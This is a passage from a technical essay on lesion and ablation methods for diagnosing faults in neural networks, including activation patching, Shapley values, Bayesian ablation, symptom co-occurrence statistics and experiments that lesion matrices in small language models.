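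| Optimal ablation | the constant a* that does least harm | How well could the network do without the component's information? |

Replacing an activation with one from another input is also called "activation patching". *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter records an activation while the model processes the first prompt, then inserts it at the same layer and position while the model processes the second. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Setting the second prompt's activation to zero would be less specific, because that would also remove any information in it that the two prompts share.

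What a patch tests depends on its direction. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), inserting an activation from an altered prompt into a normal run tests whether the original activation was necessary for the answer, while inserting a normal activation into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. The guide also warns against relying on accuracy alone, which can miss a large effect if the top answer stays the same. Measuring the raw scores that the network gives to each possible answer is usually better.

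Later layers can process a zero as a signal rather than as the absence of a component. If an activation normally varies between 8 and 12, a 0 is an input those layers have never received. Replacing the activation with its average isn't always safer. In their photograph classifiers, Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their mean did more harm than setting them to zero, perhaps because units of this type often output zero anyway. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, Li and Janson found that zeroing did more harm on average.

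Optimal ablation avoids the need to guess. The experimenter searches for the constant

a* = argmin_a E[ L( M_A(X, a), M(X) ) ]

where M(X) is the intact network's output and the loss L measures how far the lesioned output departs from it. The search starts from the mean and improves it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, allows up to 1,000 steps per component and stops early if the loss on separate validation examples no longer improves.

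No replacement that ignores the input can do less harm on average than the best constant. A random replacement amounts to a mixture of constants, and a mixture's average loss can't be lower than that of the best constant in it.

Li and Janson compared the methods on 156 components of GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should end with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much harm as zeroing, 33% as much as using the mean and 18% as much as resampling. All four methods remove all the information a component carries about the input, so the extra harm done by the other three must come from the values they substitute.

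### Disturbing the weights or a whole layer

Many hardware faults and most kinds of compression change a network's weights, so lesions to weights imitate them more directly. Random masking, the method of Roll and colleagues, zeroes a share s of the entries in a matrix W and so tests what happens when connections disappear, as they do in pruning. Multiplicative noise changes each weight in proportion to its size:

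W̃_ij = W_ij (1 + σε_ij), with each ε_ij drawn from a standard normal distribution

Adding noise in proportion to each weight's size tests how precise the network's weights need to be, and is a rough model of storing them with too few digits. Unlike noise of the same strength on every weight, it leaves small weights small.

The expected squared change to the matrix is s‖W‖² for the mask and σ²‖W‖² for the noise, so the two lesions are the same size when σ² = s. With s = 0.25, for example, σ is 0.5. At that setting, the mask shrinks the average output of the matrix from Wx to 0.75Wx, whereas the noise leaves it unchanged, so two lesions of equal size in the same place can still cause different errors.

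An experimenter can also weaken a whole layer. If the layer normally adds f(x) to the residual stream, the lesion is

x′ = x + αf(x)

Setting α to 1 leaves the layer intact, and setting it to 0 removes its contribution. Values in between show how sensitive the output is to the strength of that contribution. Adjusting α can also help locate a faulty layer. A small change in α keeps the stream close to its normal state, but it may reveal little about complete removal because the effect need not be proportional to the change.

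### Errors caused by the lesion itself

The main objection to lesion studies is that errors may come from the unfamiliar states a lesion creates in later layers rather than from the lost function.

Li and Janson distinguish deletion, which removes information, from spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Suppose a network uses a single component to tell two equally common inputs apart. Without that component's information, the network can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If an experimenter instead inserts the activation from the other input, the network confidently gives the wrong answer and the loss is infinite, even though the same information is lost in both cases. The inserted activation is normal in itself, so using only familiar activations does not prevent spoofing.

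Unfamiliar states are nevertheless common. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how they arise even when every number has a normal value. Suppose all of a network's normal activations are pairs of numbers that lie on or inside a circle of radius 1 centered at (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the circle, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it. Grant and colleagues also found that three widely used interventions moved activations away from their normal distribution.

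Some of these movements are harmless. If the next layer multiplies an activation by W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 changes nothing. Others activate a pathway that the network never normally uses, which may even produce the expected answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can happen. In a simplified version, an activation has two numbers, and only the second affects later layers. Input P produces (1, 0) and input Q produces (−1, 0), so the first number distinguishes them and the second is always zero. If we patch from P into Q along the diagonal direction (1, 1), Q's activation becomes (0, 1). The output changes because the patch has made the second number nonzero, which never happens in normal use. The change is therefore not evidence that the diagonal represents the difference between P and Q.

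Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect such cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, made sure the pathways stayed silent on every normal test prompt, and carried out about 1.4 million interventions. They then switched the pathways off to determine which interventions had depended on them.

On a task about choosing "he" or "she", measuring the distance from an altered activation to the nearest normal one did worse than chance at identifying interventions that had succeeded through a hidden pathway. When one such intervention was compared with one that worked properly, this check ranked the two correctly only 21–46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

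Liu and Chen had more success by looking at later layers. They repeated each intervention while restricting every later unit to the range it shows in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the preference for that answer disappeared. This measure ranked the pairs correctly 82–100% of the time when the planted pathway pushed individual units outside their normal ranges. It was much less reliable when every unit stayed within its range and only their combination was abnormal. A refined version helped in some models but not all.

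Hidden pathways may be uncommon. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual units outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share reached about 30% on a grammar task, but only when the researchers optimised an intervention after excluding the directions most likely to carry the real signal. These experiments tested interventions that produce an expected answer, whereas lesion studies mostly count wrong answers. Experimenters could still use the same kind of test to check whether an error depends on abnormal activity in later layers.

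Each remedy leaves part of the problem unsolved:

- Counterfactual ablation keeps most of the input the same, but somebody has to construct a suitable pair of inputs for every task, and the replacement may still give away useful information about the original.
- Optimal ablation needs no such pairs, though Li and Janson acknowledge that every available constant might still mislead the later layers slightly. The best constant also depends on the set of inputs used to find it.
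- Training a network with units randomly switched off teaches later layers to treat zero as "missing". It also encourages the network to duplicate its work, and it can't help with a network that someone else has already trained.
- Grant and colleagues add a training penalty that keeps altered activations close to normal ones. This reduces harmless and harmful departures alike, without identifying which is which.

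The least harmful lesion may not be the most useful for diagnosis, because real faults can spoof a component's output as well as delete it. A corrupted weight may make a component output a large wrong value, and later layers will respond to that value even if nothing like it has reached them before. An experimenter should minimise spoofing when measuring what a healthy component contributes, but should imitate the actual damage, including any unfamiliar states it causes, when building a catalogue of faults.

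### Controls

Errors after a lesion are weak evidence about a component unless we know what errors other lesions would cause. Suppose an experimenter removes ten attention heads that seem to handle people's names, and the model starts confusing names. She should also remove many random sets of ten heads and see how often they cause the same confusion. The random sets should come from the same layers as the original ten, because a lesion's effect can depend on its depth. In the image networks of Morcos and colleagues, lesions to early layers did more harm than lesions to late ones.

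Lesions of equal size can differ greatly in how much harm they do, and some errors may appear in any badly impaired model. The experimenter can therefore adjust the severity of two lesions until they cause the same overall harm, then compare the types of error. Hinton and Shallice made such a comparison with two lesions that happened to leave their reading network about equally accurate. However, two models with equal accuracy may have different symptom burdens, and models matched on one task may be unequal on another.

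Testing lesions at only one severity can also mislead. In Plaut and Shallice's network, the advantage for abstract words appeared after severe damage, so a study of mild lesions could easily have missed it. Meyes and colleagues removed 1%, 5%, 10% and 25% of the filters in each layer of VGG-19. Larger lesions generally did more harm, but the amount of harm varied greatly between layers.

Random lesions need to be repeated with different random seeds, the numbers that determine which weights a mask removes. Otherwise, the effect of removing one unusual set of weights can be mistaken for a property of the whole matrix. Repeating the experiment on retrained networks tests whether the result holds for that kind of network in general. This matters less to an operator who has an intact copy of her own model to lesion.

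### Why single lesions miss redundancy

In a hypothetical network, components A and B can each do the same job. Accuracy is 90% when the network is intact, 90% without A, 90% without B and 40% without both. When each component is lesioned alone, its measured contribution is 0 because the other is sufficient to maintain accuracy, even though the two together account for 50 percentage points.

This is an extreme case of a general problem. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that the measured effect of patching one component also includes its interactions with others. These interactions grow with the distance between the original activation and its replacement, and are negligible only where the network responds almost linearly. The measured effect of a drastic lesion therefore also depends on the current state of the rest of the network.

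The Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work fairly, takes combinations into account. Let v(S) be the network's performance when only the components in the set S are intact. With n components in total, the value of component i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that does not include i. An equivalent procedure is to lesion everything, restore the components one at a time in random order, and record how much performance improves when i returns. The average improvement over all possible orders is the Shapley value.

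In the example, accuracy starts at 40%. Whichever of A and B we restore first adds 50 points, and the other then adds nothing, so each averages 25 points across the two orders. The values always add up to the difference in performance between the intact network and the fully lesioned one, which is 50 points here. Interchangeable components receive equal values, and a component that never makes a difference receives 0.

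The Shapley value doesn't tell us whether two components are redundant. A network in which A and B each contribute 25 points independently gives the same values:

| | Redundant components | Independent components |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90 | 90 |
| Without A | 90 | 65 |
| Without B | 90 | 65 |
| Without both | 40 | 40 |
| Credit from single lesions | 0 each | 25 each |
| Shapley value | 25 each | 25 each |
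| Interaction | −50 | 0 |

The last row is v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither), which is negative when the components overlap and positive when they contribute more together than separately. Overlap matters for diagnosis because a fault in A causes errors in the independent network but none in the redundant one until B fails too, so nobody could detect the fault earlier from errors on these questions.

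### Shapley values in a trained network

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single lesions with Shapley values in a 19-unit network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. The intact network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. Removing unit 0 had little effect, but cutting only its connection to itself did more harm than cutting any other connection.

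Unit 0 selects the action "do nothing". An input unit excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. When the researchers cut only the self-connection, unit 0 became overactive and the player often stopped moving. When they also cut the connection from the input unit, the network recovered. Removing unit 0 entirely was also harmless, because nothing was left to select inaction. The Shapley analysis ranked unit 0 as the most influential unit. It gave the connection from the input unit a negative value because cutting it improved performance on average, although that connection had seemed unimportant when it was lesioned alone.

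Neuroscientists call this kind of recovery a paradoxical lesion effect. A second fault can hide the symptoms of the first, even in a network that cannot learn or reorganise itself.

Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical, because n components have 2ⁿ possible combinations of lesions. The 156 components of GPT-2 small have nearly 10⁴⁷. Researchers therefore sample m random orders and average the changes they observe:

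φ̂_i = (1/m) Σ_k [ v(S_k ∪ {i}) − v(S_k) ]

S_k contains the components restored before i in order k. With 1,000 orders, GPT-2 small would require about 157,000 tests, each on a whole set of prompts. Halving the random error takes four times as many orders. Fakhar and Hilgetag used 1,000 orders for each component and got results consistent with larger samples, but they caution that other networks may need more. For interactions between pairs of connections, they could run only 100.

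The same method can analyse natural damage. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* applies it to 150 brain areas, plus one region that represents the rest of the brain. The researchers had to rely on the combinations of lesions that strokes produced, whereas Fakhar and Hilgetag could choose which lesions to combine.

Shapley values have other drawbacks as a basis for diagnosis. When an experimenter restores component i, half of the other components are missing on average, so much of the analysis is done with the network far from its normal state. A real fault may affect only one component, and a single lesion imitates such a fault better. A Shapley value is also a single number. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* compares it to a rating of each musician's contribution to a whole performance,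 which doesn't show when in the piece that musician mattered. An experimenter can partly address this by calculating a separate value for each symptom, with v(S) as the rate of that symptom.

### Inferring a distribution over lesions

Bayesian ablation keeps more of the information about combinations. Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, consider every possible mask m, a list of which units to keep and which to set to zero. They then calculate which masks are likely, given that the network performs a task t correctly:

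P(m | t, correct) = w(m) / Σ_m′ w(m′), with w(m) = p(m) / (1 − p(m))

p(m) is the network's score on the task under mask m, between 0 and 1. If every mask is equally likely beforehand, then under Bayes' theorem each mask's weight would be p(m), and a mask with a score of 0.95 would be less than twice as probable as one with a score of 0.50. Nam and colleagues instead use the odds, p(m)/(1 − p(m)), which make the first mask 19 times as probable as the second. This separates good masks from bad ones more clearly, but the results are no longer ordinary Bayesian probabilities.

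In the example with two redundant components, the three masks that keep at least one component each have a score of 0.9 and a weight of 9. The mask that removes both has a score of 0.4 and a weight of about 0.67. A and B therefore each have a 65% probability of being intact. If they were independent, the probability that both are missing would be about 12%. It is actually 2.4%, which shows that the network requires at least one of them.

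For a single unit, a probability near 1 means the task requires it, and a probability near 0 means it interferes. If the unit makes no difference, the probability is about one half. Nam and colleagues define a unit's importance as 1 − H, where H is the entropy of this probability in bits. By this measure, A has an importance of only about 0.07, so single-unit importance scores can still understate redundancy that is visible in the full distribution.

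They tested the method on a small network that predicts the features of 350 animals. One layer of 24 units represents which of 36 kinds of feature to report, such as an animal's category. Many units were highly active during a task but unimportant to it. When the network performed a task correctly, knowing whether one unit was intact typically reduced the uncertainty about which task it was by only about 4%. Knowing the whole mask, which records which units were intact, reduced it by 83%.

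Even 24 units have about 17 million possible masks, and the exact calculation took nearly 100 GPU-hours. Nam and colleagues also trained a second network to generate masks with approximately the right probabilities. This approximation needed about 1% of the computation, and its results differed from the exact ones by small but statistically significant amounts. It becomes harder to train as the number of units grows, and the researchers have not yet shown that the method works on other networks.

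Bayesian ablation infers which lesions are compatible with correct answers, but diagnosis requires inferring lesions from particular errors. Bayesian ablation also uses a uniform prior, which treats all masks as equally likely, so a typical mask removes half of the units. To diagnose a fault, we would need to use the observed pattern of errors in place of correct performance, and replace the uniform prior with an estimate of how often each kind of damage occurs.

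## What can co-occurring errors show that an accuracy score cannot?

An accuracy score measures how often a network fails, but not whether different errors appear in the same responses. Knowing which errors occur together could help with diagnosis. If one damaged component causes two kinds of error, they should tend to appear together, because both arise on questions that need that component. If two unrelated faults cause them, they should appear together only about as often as expected by chance.

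### Measuring co-occurrence

The raw material is a table with one row for each response and one column for each symptom. A cell contains 1 if the response shows the symptom and 0 if it doesn't. For any two symptoms, A and B, the phi coefficient measures how strongly they are associated:

φ = (p_AB − p_A p_B) / √(p_A (1 − p_A) p_B (1 − p_B))

p_A and p_B are the shares of responses with each symptom, and p_AB is the share with both. The numerator compares the actual overlap with the overlap expected by chance. The denominator rescales the result so that φ is 1 if the symptoms always appear together and 0 if they are unrelated. φ is the standard correlation coefficient applied to 0s and 1s.

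Suppose that 30 of a damaged model's 100 responses contain a factual error and 30 contain a grammatical one. By chance, about 9 should contain both. If 27 do, φ = (0.27 − 0.09) / 0.21 = 0.86. If only 9 do, φ = 0. In both cases the model is 70% accurate on both facts and grammar and its symptom burden is 0.6, so these scores can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

The phi coefficient (φ) can understate the connection between two types of error when one is much rarer than the other. If 30 of 100 responses have a factual error and 10 have a grammatical one, φ can't exceed 0.51, even if every grammatical error occurs alongside a factual one.

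What a correlation means also depends on what differs between the rows of the table:

| Each row is | What differs between rows | What a positive correlation shows |
|---|---|---|
| a response from one damaged model | the question | the same questions trigger both errors |
| a copy of one model with its own lesion | the damage | the same lesions cause both errors |
| a separately trained model | size, age, training data and much else | the same models are prone to both errors |

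An operator with one faulty model can build only the kind of table described in the top row. A catalogue of lesions provides the kind in the middle row. Most published research on common factors in language models uses the kind in the bottom row, which is the least informative about damage.

### How severity creates co-occurrence

Pooling lesions of different strengths can produce a correlation that is absent at every strength:

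| | Responses | Factual errors | Grammatical errors | Both | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild impairment | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Severe impairment | 100 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Pooled | 200 | 60 | 60 | 26 | 0.19 |

In the pooled data, 26 responses contain both errors, compared with the 18 expected by chance. A response with a factual error probably came from the severely impaired group, where grammatical errors are also common. For both symptoms, one group's error rate is 0.2 below the average and the other's is 0.2 above it. This adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the numerator of the formula, and dividing by 0.21 gives 0.19, so the difference in severity accounts for the whole correlation.

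The remedy is to compare lesions of equal severity, for instance by calculating φ at each severity level and averaging the results. Roll and colleagues compared the symptoms of different components within the same model, layer and severity setting, then repeated the comparison on lesions with similar symptom burdens.

We should match lesions rather than individual responses. If we kept only the responses with exactly one of the two errors, every response with a factual error would lack a grammatical one, and φ would be −1 whatever the damage. It is also safer to estimate severity from a separate set of questions, because a symptom burden includes the symptoms being compared.

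Differences in question difficulty can produce the same misleading correlation. If the two groups in the table were easy and hard questions, all put to one damaged model, φ would still be 0.19, even though the damage is constant. To test whether the errors still appear together when difficulty is held fixed, we can ask each question many times with random sampling and calculate φ within each question.

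### Clusters and common factors

Twenty-one symptoms make 210 pairs, too many to interpret one by one, so clustering is used to sort the symptoms into groups. A common procedure treats 1 − φ as the distance between two symptoms and repeatedly joins the closest symptoms or groups until those that remain are far apart. The resulting groups resemble the syndromes described in neuropsychology.

Factor analysis goes further and tries to explain the correlations by a few unobserved variables. As *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains, it separates the variation that several measures share from the variation specific to each one. With a single factor F, the standardised score on symptom j is

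x_j = λ_j F + e_j

where the loading λ_j is the strength of the factor's effect on that symptom and e_j is everything else. If the e_j are unrelated, the correlation between symptoms j and k is λ_j λ_k. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 would therefore produce correlations of 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48, and factor analysis works backwards from the correlations to the loadings. Principal component analysis, a related method, looks for the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation, without setting aside the part specific to each column.

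A good fit by a one-factor model doesn't prove that the symptoms share a single cause. Suppose three independent faults occur across many damaged copies of a model. Fault P raises the rates of symptoms A and B, fault Q raises the rates of B and C, and fault R raises the rates of A and C, all by the same amount. Each symptom has two causes, and any two symptoms have one cause in common, so every correlation is 0.5. One factor with a loading of about 0.71 on each symptom reproduces these correlations perfectly, although no fault affects all three symptoms.

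A common cause could be something other than a damaged representation. Every answer passes through the last layers and the unembedding matrix, so a fault there can corrupt facts, grammar and arithmetic together while the earlier representations of all three remain intact. The common cause may also just be overall damage or question difficulty, as in the pooled example. Repeating the analysis with damage severity and question difficulty held fixed can weaken these two explanations, but it can't rule out a fault in the shared output layers. Testing for such a fault requires an intervention, such as restoring the output weights from a reference model and checking whether all the errors disappear together.

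### Common factors in benchmark scores

Researchers who compare separately trained models usually find one dominant factor in their benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor that accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports a similar first component that accounts for 79.4% among frontier models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

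There are exceptions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that all six benchmarks it compares are positively correlated, but a programming test and a test of hard general knowledge have a correlation of only 0.04. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* identifies a small second component, of borderline significance, that combines skill at agentic tasks with weakness in vision and mathematics. The component is named after Anthropic's Claude models, which often have this profile.

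The dominant factor probably comes largely from differences in overall ability between models, which create the same problem as differences in severity between lesions. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks whose results span a long period. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. One factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and models with more parameters tended to score higher on it. When Kearns controlled for model size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative.

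Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size, but the evidence is mixed. In an analysis that included size and applied a logistic transformation to the scores, two large factors replaced the dominant one, explaining 41% and 36% of the shared variance. But the transformation alone gave almost the same split (41% and 37%), so the number of large factors depended on the scale of the scores. In *One Capability or Many?*, which used different benchmarks, a similar transformation made the first component larger.

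Whatever the general factor is, we can infer little from it about lesions within one model. Expensive cars tend to have both better brakes and better stereos, but a brake fault doesn't affect the stereo. Similarly, a larger training budget may improve a model's mathematics and its knowledge of history, even if separate components support them and a lesion could impair either one alone. The correlation between programming and general knowledge is near zero, but a fault in the unembedding matrix could still ruin both.

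Psychologists have encountered this problem when studying people. *DTVEM-RE* (2026) recounts Peter Molenaar's 2004 argument that conclusions about differences between people generally do not transfer to processes within one person. In a later study of 40 outpatients with anxiety or depression, the connections between symptoms in individual patients differed substantially from the whole-group pattern. Kearns likewise makes no causal claims from the benchmark data and suggests that future researchers intervene on the models themselves.

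### Models that make the same mistakes

Benchmark scores average over questions, but Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers question by question in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on the other. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for shared company and architecture.

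Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because models choose some wrong options more often than others. If one of three wrong options attracts 80% of wrong answers and the other two attract 10% each, two models that err independently will agree 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of the time when both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline that accounts for how often each model is wrong and how often other models' wrong answers to the same question agree.

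Tempting wrong options seem to cause shared errors in practice. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four models all failed the same 6 of 46 graduate-level science questions. It suggests that shared biases from training, shared misconceptions or flaws in the questions could explain this.

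None of these studies involved lesions, so they matter to diagnosis mainly as a warning that a faulty model and a lesioned copy may fail on the same questions simply because many models, including intact ones, get them wrong.

### Errors created by the measurement

Because lesion experiments can produce many thousands of responses, researchers often use another language model to score them. A scorer that confuses two symptoms will make them appear to occur together more often than they do. Suppose factual and grammatical errors each occur in 30% of responses, independently, but the scorer wrongly reports a grammatical error in half of the responses that have only a factual error. The recorded φ will be 0.33 when the true value is 0.

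A general impression of a response can also affect every score it receives, a bias known as the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in automatic essay scoring. Scores for different traits were highly correlated (0.48–0.79), but mostly because good essays are good in several ways. After a statistical model accounted for differences in essay quality, the remaining correlation averaged 0.264. When language models and two humans scored the same traits, no language model showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected human.

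Scoring each criterion in a separate request, as in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), should reduce this bias, but it won't help if the scorer misunderstands a symptom. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared models from seven providers and found that a common component explained 85% of the variation in their scores for sentiment, but 60% on average across all the qualities the models rated.

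Roll and colleagues had two other models rescore some of their lesion data. One agreed with the original scorer on 93.6% of judgements, but most symptoms are absent from most responses, so two scorers will often agree by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, that model scored 0.455 and the other 0.026. Roll and colleagues therefore put more weight on whole profiles than on single symptoms. They also used a simple program instead of the scorer to measure properties such as word repetition.

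The decoding method can also create symptoms. Under greedy decoding, a model always outputs the token with the highest score, which makes results repeatable, but a model that begins to repeat itself may never stop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that one small reasoning model looped in 30% of its responses under greedy decoding, and that a model's confidence in continuing a repetition grows as the repetition goes on. A loop can fill the whole response, so a scorer may mark it as repetitive, off topic and incomplete, even though all three symptoms have the same cause. The loop also leaves no room for errors the model would have made later in a normal answer.

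Random sampling and repetition penalties suppress loops and can change which symptoms occur together. Roll and colleagues found a resemblance between symptom co-occurrence in language models and in people with aphasia, but it disappeared when they switched to such settings. A loop can still be a sign of damage, provided that the reference model doesn't loop on the same prompt with the same settings. The model that looped in 30% of its responses had learned from a larger model that rarely looped under the same decoding settings, and *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* traces the difference to errors in what the smaller model learned.

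Every other symptom needs the same comparison. When Roll and colleagues gave their models open-ended prompts, the rate of symptoms such as repetition, stock phrases and drifting off topic averaged 33.4% in the lesioned models and 32.3% in the intact ones. Almost all of these symptoms would probably have appeared without the lesions.

Errors that the intact model already made can also distort co-occurrence. Suppose an intact model makes both a factual and a grammatical error on 10 of 100 questions, and neither on the other 90. Damage then adds factual errors on 30 of those 90 and grammatical errors on 30, with both on 10, the number expected by chance. φ is 0.17 over all 100 questions but 0 over the 90 that the intact model answered correctly. Subtracting the intact model's average error rates would not reveal this. The experimenter has to compare the two models question by question and calculate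 φ from the questions that the intact model answered without either error.

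## Which errors follow when parts of a language model are lesioned?

Roll and colleagues compared the errors that follow damage to each type of weight matrix in five small language models, and found real but small differences. Other groups have looked for lesions that make a model's errors resemble those of people with aphasia, and report much more striking results. Both kinds of experiment show which errors follow from a known lesion. An operator with a faulty model needs to know how far either would help her infer the damage from the errors.

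### Attention lesions and feed-forward lesions

Roll and colleagues used models with about a billion parameters each: Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, each with and without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests), and an instruction-tuned Gemma 3. They lesioned one matrix in one layer at a time, either an attention matrix (query, key, value or output) or a feed-forward matrix (gate, up or down). Each lesion zeroed 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the matrix's entries.

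The lesioned models then answered 20 prompts, including "Tell me about your first job", "Please repeat exactly: catastrophe" and "Do you cut grass with an axe?" An automatic scorer checked 112,426 responses for the 21 symptoms.

Some lesions had obvious effects when Gemma was asked to describe a scene in which a boy pushes a girl. It repeated one sentence over and over after losing a key matrix in a middle layer, and wrote "the" again and again after losing the gate matrix in its first layer. After losing an up matrix, it wrote, "She has a thing. The boy has a thing."

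On average, though, the two groups of lesions had similar effects. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of responses after feed-forward lesions and 56.8% after attention lesions. The average symptom burden was 1.445 after feed-forward lesions and 1.350 after attention lesions.

The mixture of symptoms differed somewhat more. To measure this, Roll and colleagues compared feed-forward and attention lesions within each of 360 combinations of model, layer and severity. If f_j and a_j are the average rates of symptom j after feed-forward and attention lesions, the distance between the two profiles is

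d = √( Σ_j (f_j − a_j)² )

The distance between the symptom profiles of attention and feed-forward lesions was 3.73 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.45 to 5.66. Unclear meaning was 2.72 points more common after feed-forward lesions, which accounts for more than half of the squared distance. Feed-forward lesions also led to more stock phrases and more drifting off topic, but these differences were not individually significant after correction for multiple tests. False starts were significantly more common after feed-forward lesions too, which does not fit well with the researchers' summary that attention damage is the kind that mainly impairs fluency and phonology (the sounds of words).

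The contrast seems to follow the structure of the transformer. Of the 35 ways to divide seven matrices into a group of three and a group of four, the division into feed-forward and attention matrices gave the largest distance. The second-largest distance was 3.27 points, and the typical division that ignores this structure gave 1.16.

Greater overall harm from feed-forward lesions doesn't explain the contrast either. When Roll and colleagues compared lesions with similar symptom burdens, the distance was 4.60 points. It was 3.20 without the symptoms most sensitive to the decoding method (loops, stock phrases and drifting off topic). It rose to 8.05 for lesions that removed a whole matrix. The result was weakest for the 11 symptoms that passed the strictest test of scoring reliability, with a distance of 1.54 points that was only borderline significant.

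### What the difference is worth to a diagnostician

A difference between groups can be beyond reasonable doubt and still reveal little about a single case. Suppose an operator knows that one matrix in her model has failed, and considers attention and feed-forward damage equally likely. She then sees one response with a symptom. By Bayes' theorem,

P(feed-forward | symptom) = 0.594 / (0.594 + 0.568) = 0.511

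The symptom has raised the probability of feed-forward damage from 50% to 51%. A response without symptoms would have lowered it to 48%.

If every response were independent evidence of this strength, she would need about 2,100 of them, on average, to become 95% sure. That figure is optimistic because all the responses from one faulty model come from the same lesion. Collecting more of them only gives a more precise estimate of that lesion's symptom rate, and many attention and feed-forward lesions could have the same rate.

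A whole error profile is somewhat more informative. Roll and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart from the profile of a single lesion, which summarises responses to at most 20 prompts. When tested on a model it had not seen in training, a classifier averaged 55.3% accuracy across the two groups, compared with 50% for guessing. If it is equally accurate on both, an operator who initially considered the groups equally likely would be about 55% confident in its answer.

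She could do better by training a classifier on lesions of her own reference model. In the closest test Roll and colleagues ran, a classifier trained on lesions of the same models at other severities was still only 57.1% accurate.

The task is hard because profiles also depend on the lesion's severity and the random choice of weights. Raising the severity by one step typically moved a profile by 3.68 points, almost exactly as much as switching from attention to feed-forward damage. In a smaller check on Gemma, Roll and colleagues zeroed 75% of a matrix several times with different random seeds. Two such lesions to the same matrix had profiles 13.5 points apart on average, while a lesion to a key matrix and one to a feed-forward matrix were 17.3 points apart.

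This also affects how we should read the most impressive control, which matched 96 feed-forward lesions to attention lesions that changed the model's next-token predictions by a similar amount. The median distance between the matched profiles was 28.3 points. Although this is much larger than 3.73, it is a distance between individual lesions, and two attention lesions matched in the same way might also be far apart.

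The size of each matrix may be better evidence of where the damage is than the model's errors are. In the first 13 layers of Gemma, the gate matrices contain 103.5 million weights and the key matrices 3.8 million. If random bit flips were equally harmful in both, a harmful one would be 27 times as likely to be in a gate matrix as in a key matrix, before anyone looked at the errors. A classifier with 55.3% accuracy changes these odds by a factor of only about 1.2.

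A battery designed to tell components apart might well do better than one adapted from clinical tests. The clinical battery also misses some obvious damage. When Roll and colleagues removed all the key matrices from those 13 layers, Gemma's responses shrank to about a tenth of their normal length, while removing the same number of weights at random left the length unchanged. But a second scorer, using ten of the symptoms, found at least one in 20% of the shortened responses, the same rate as in the intact model, so counting words would have been a better test for this damage.

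### Depth and model size

The depth of a lesion mattered more than its type. Early layers were the most vulnerable, and lesions in roughly the last 30% of the network had almost no effect on symptoms. An operator who relied on these prompts could easily miss a fault in those late layers.

The kinds of symptom also changed with depth. Missing function words and word endings were most common after lesions to the earliest layers. Several semantic symptoms, including unclear meaning and invented words, were concentrated in the first half of the network. False starts, halting text and errors resembling slips in the sounds of words peaked about 60% of the way through. Roll and colleagues found this order surprising because we might expect a network to process the form of words before their meaning. They speculate that the early layers do the essential work on meaning and grammar, while the later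 layers handle the details of the output.

I would be cautious about the late peaks.

The researchers scaled each symptom to its own maximum, which hides how rare some of them are. Phonological symptoms appeared in 0.2% of responses on average and fluency symptoms in 1.4%, so a peak may reflect very few responses.

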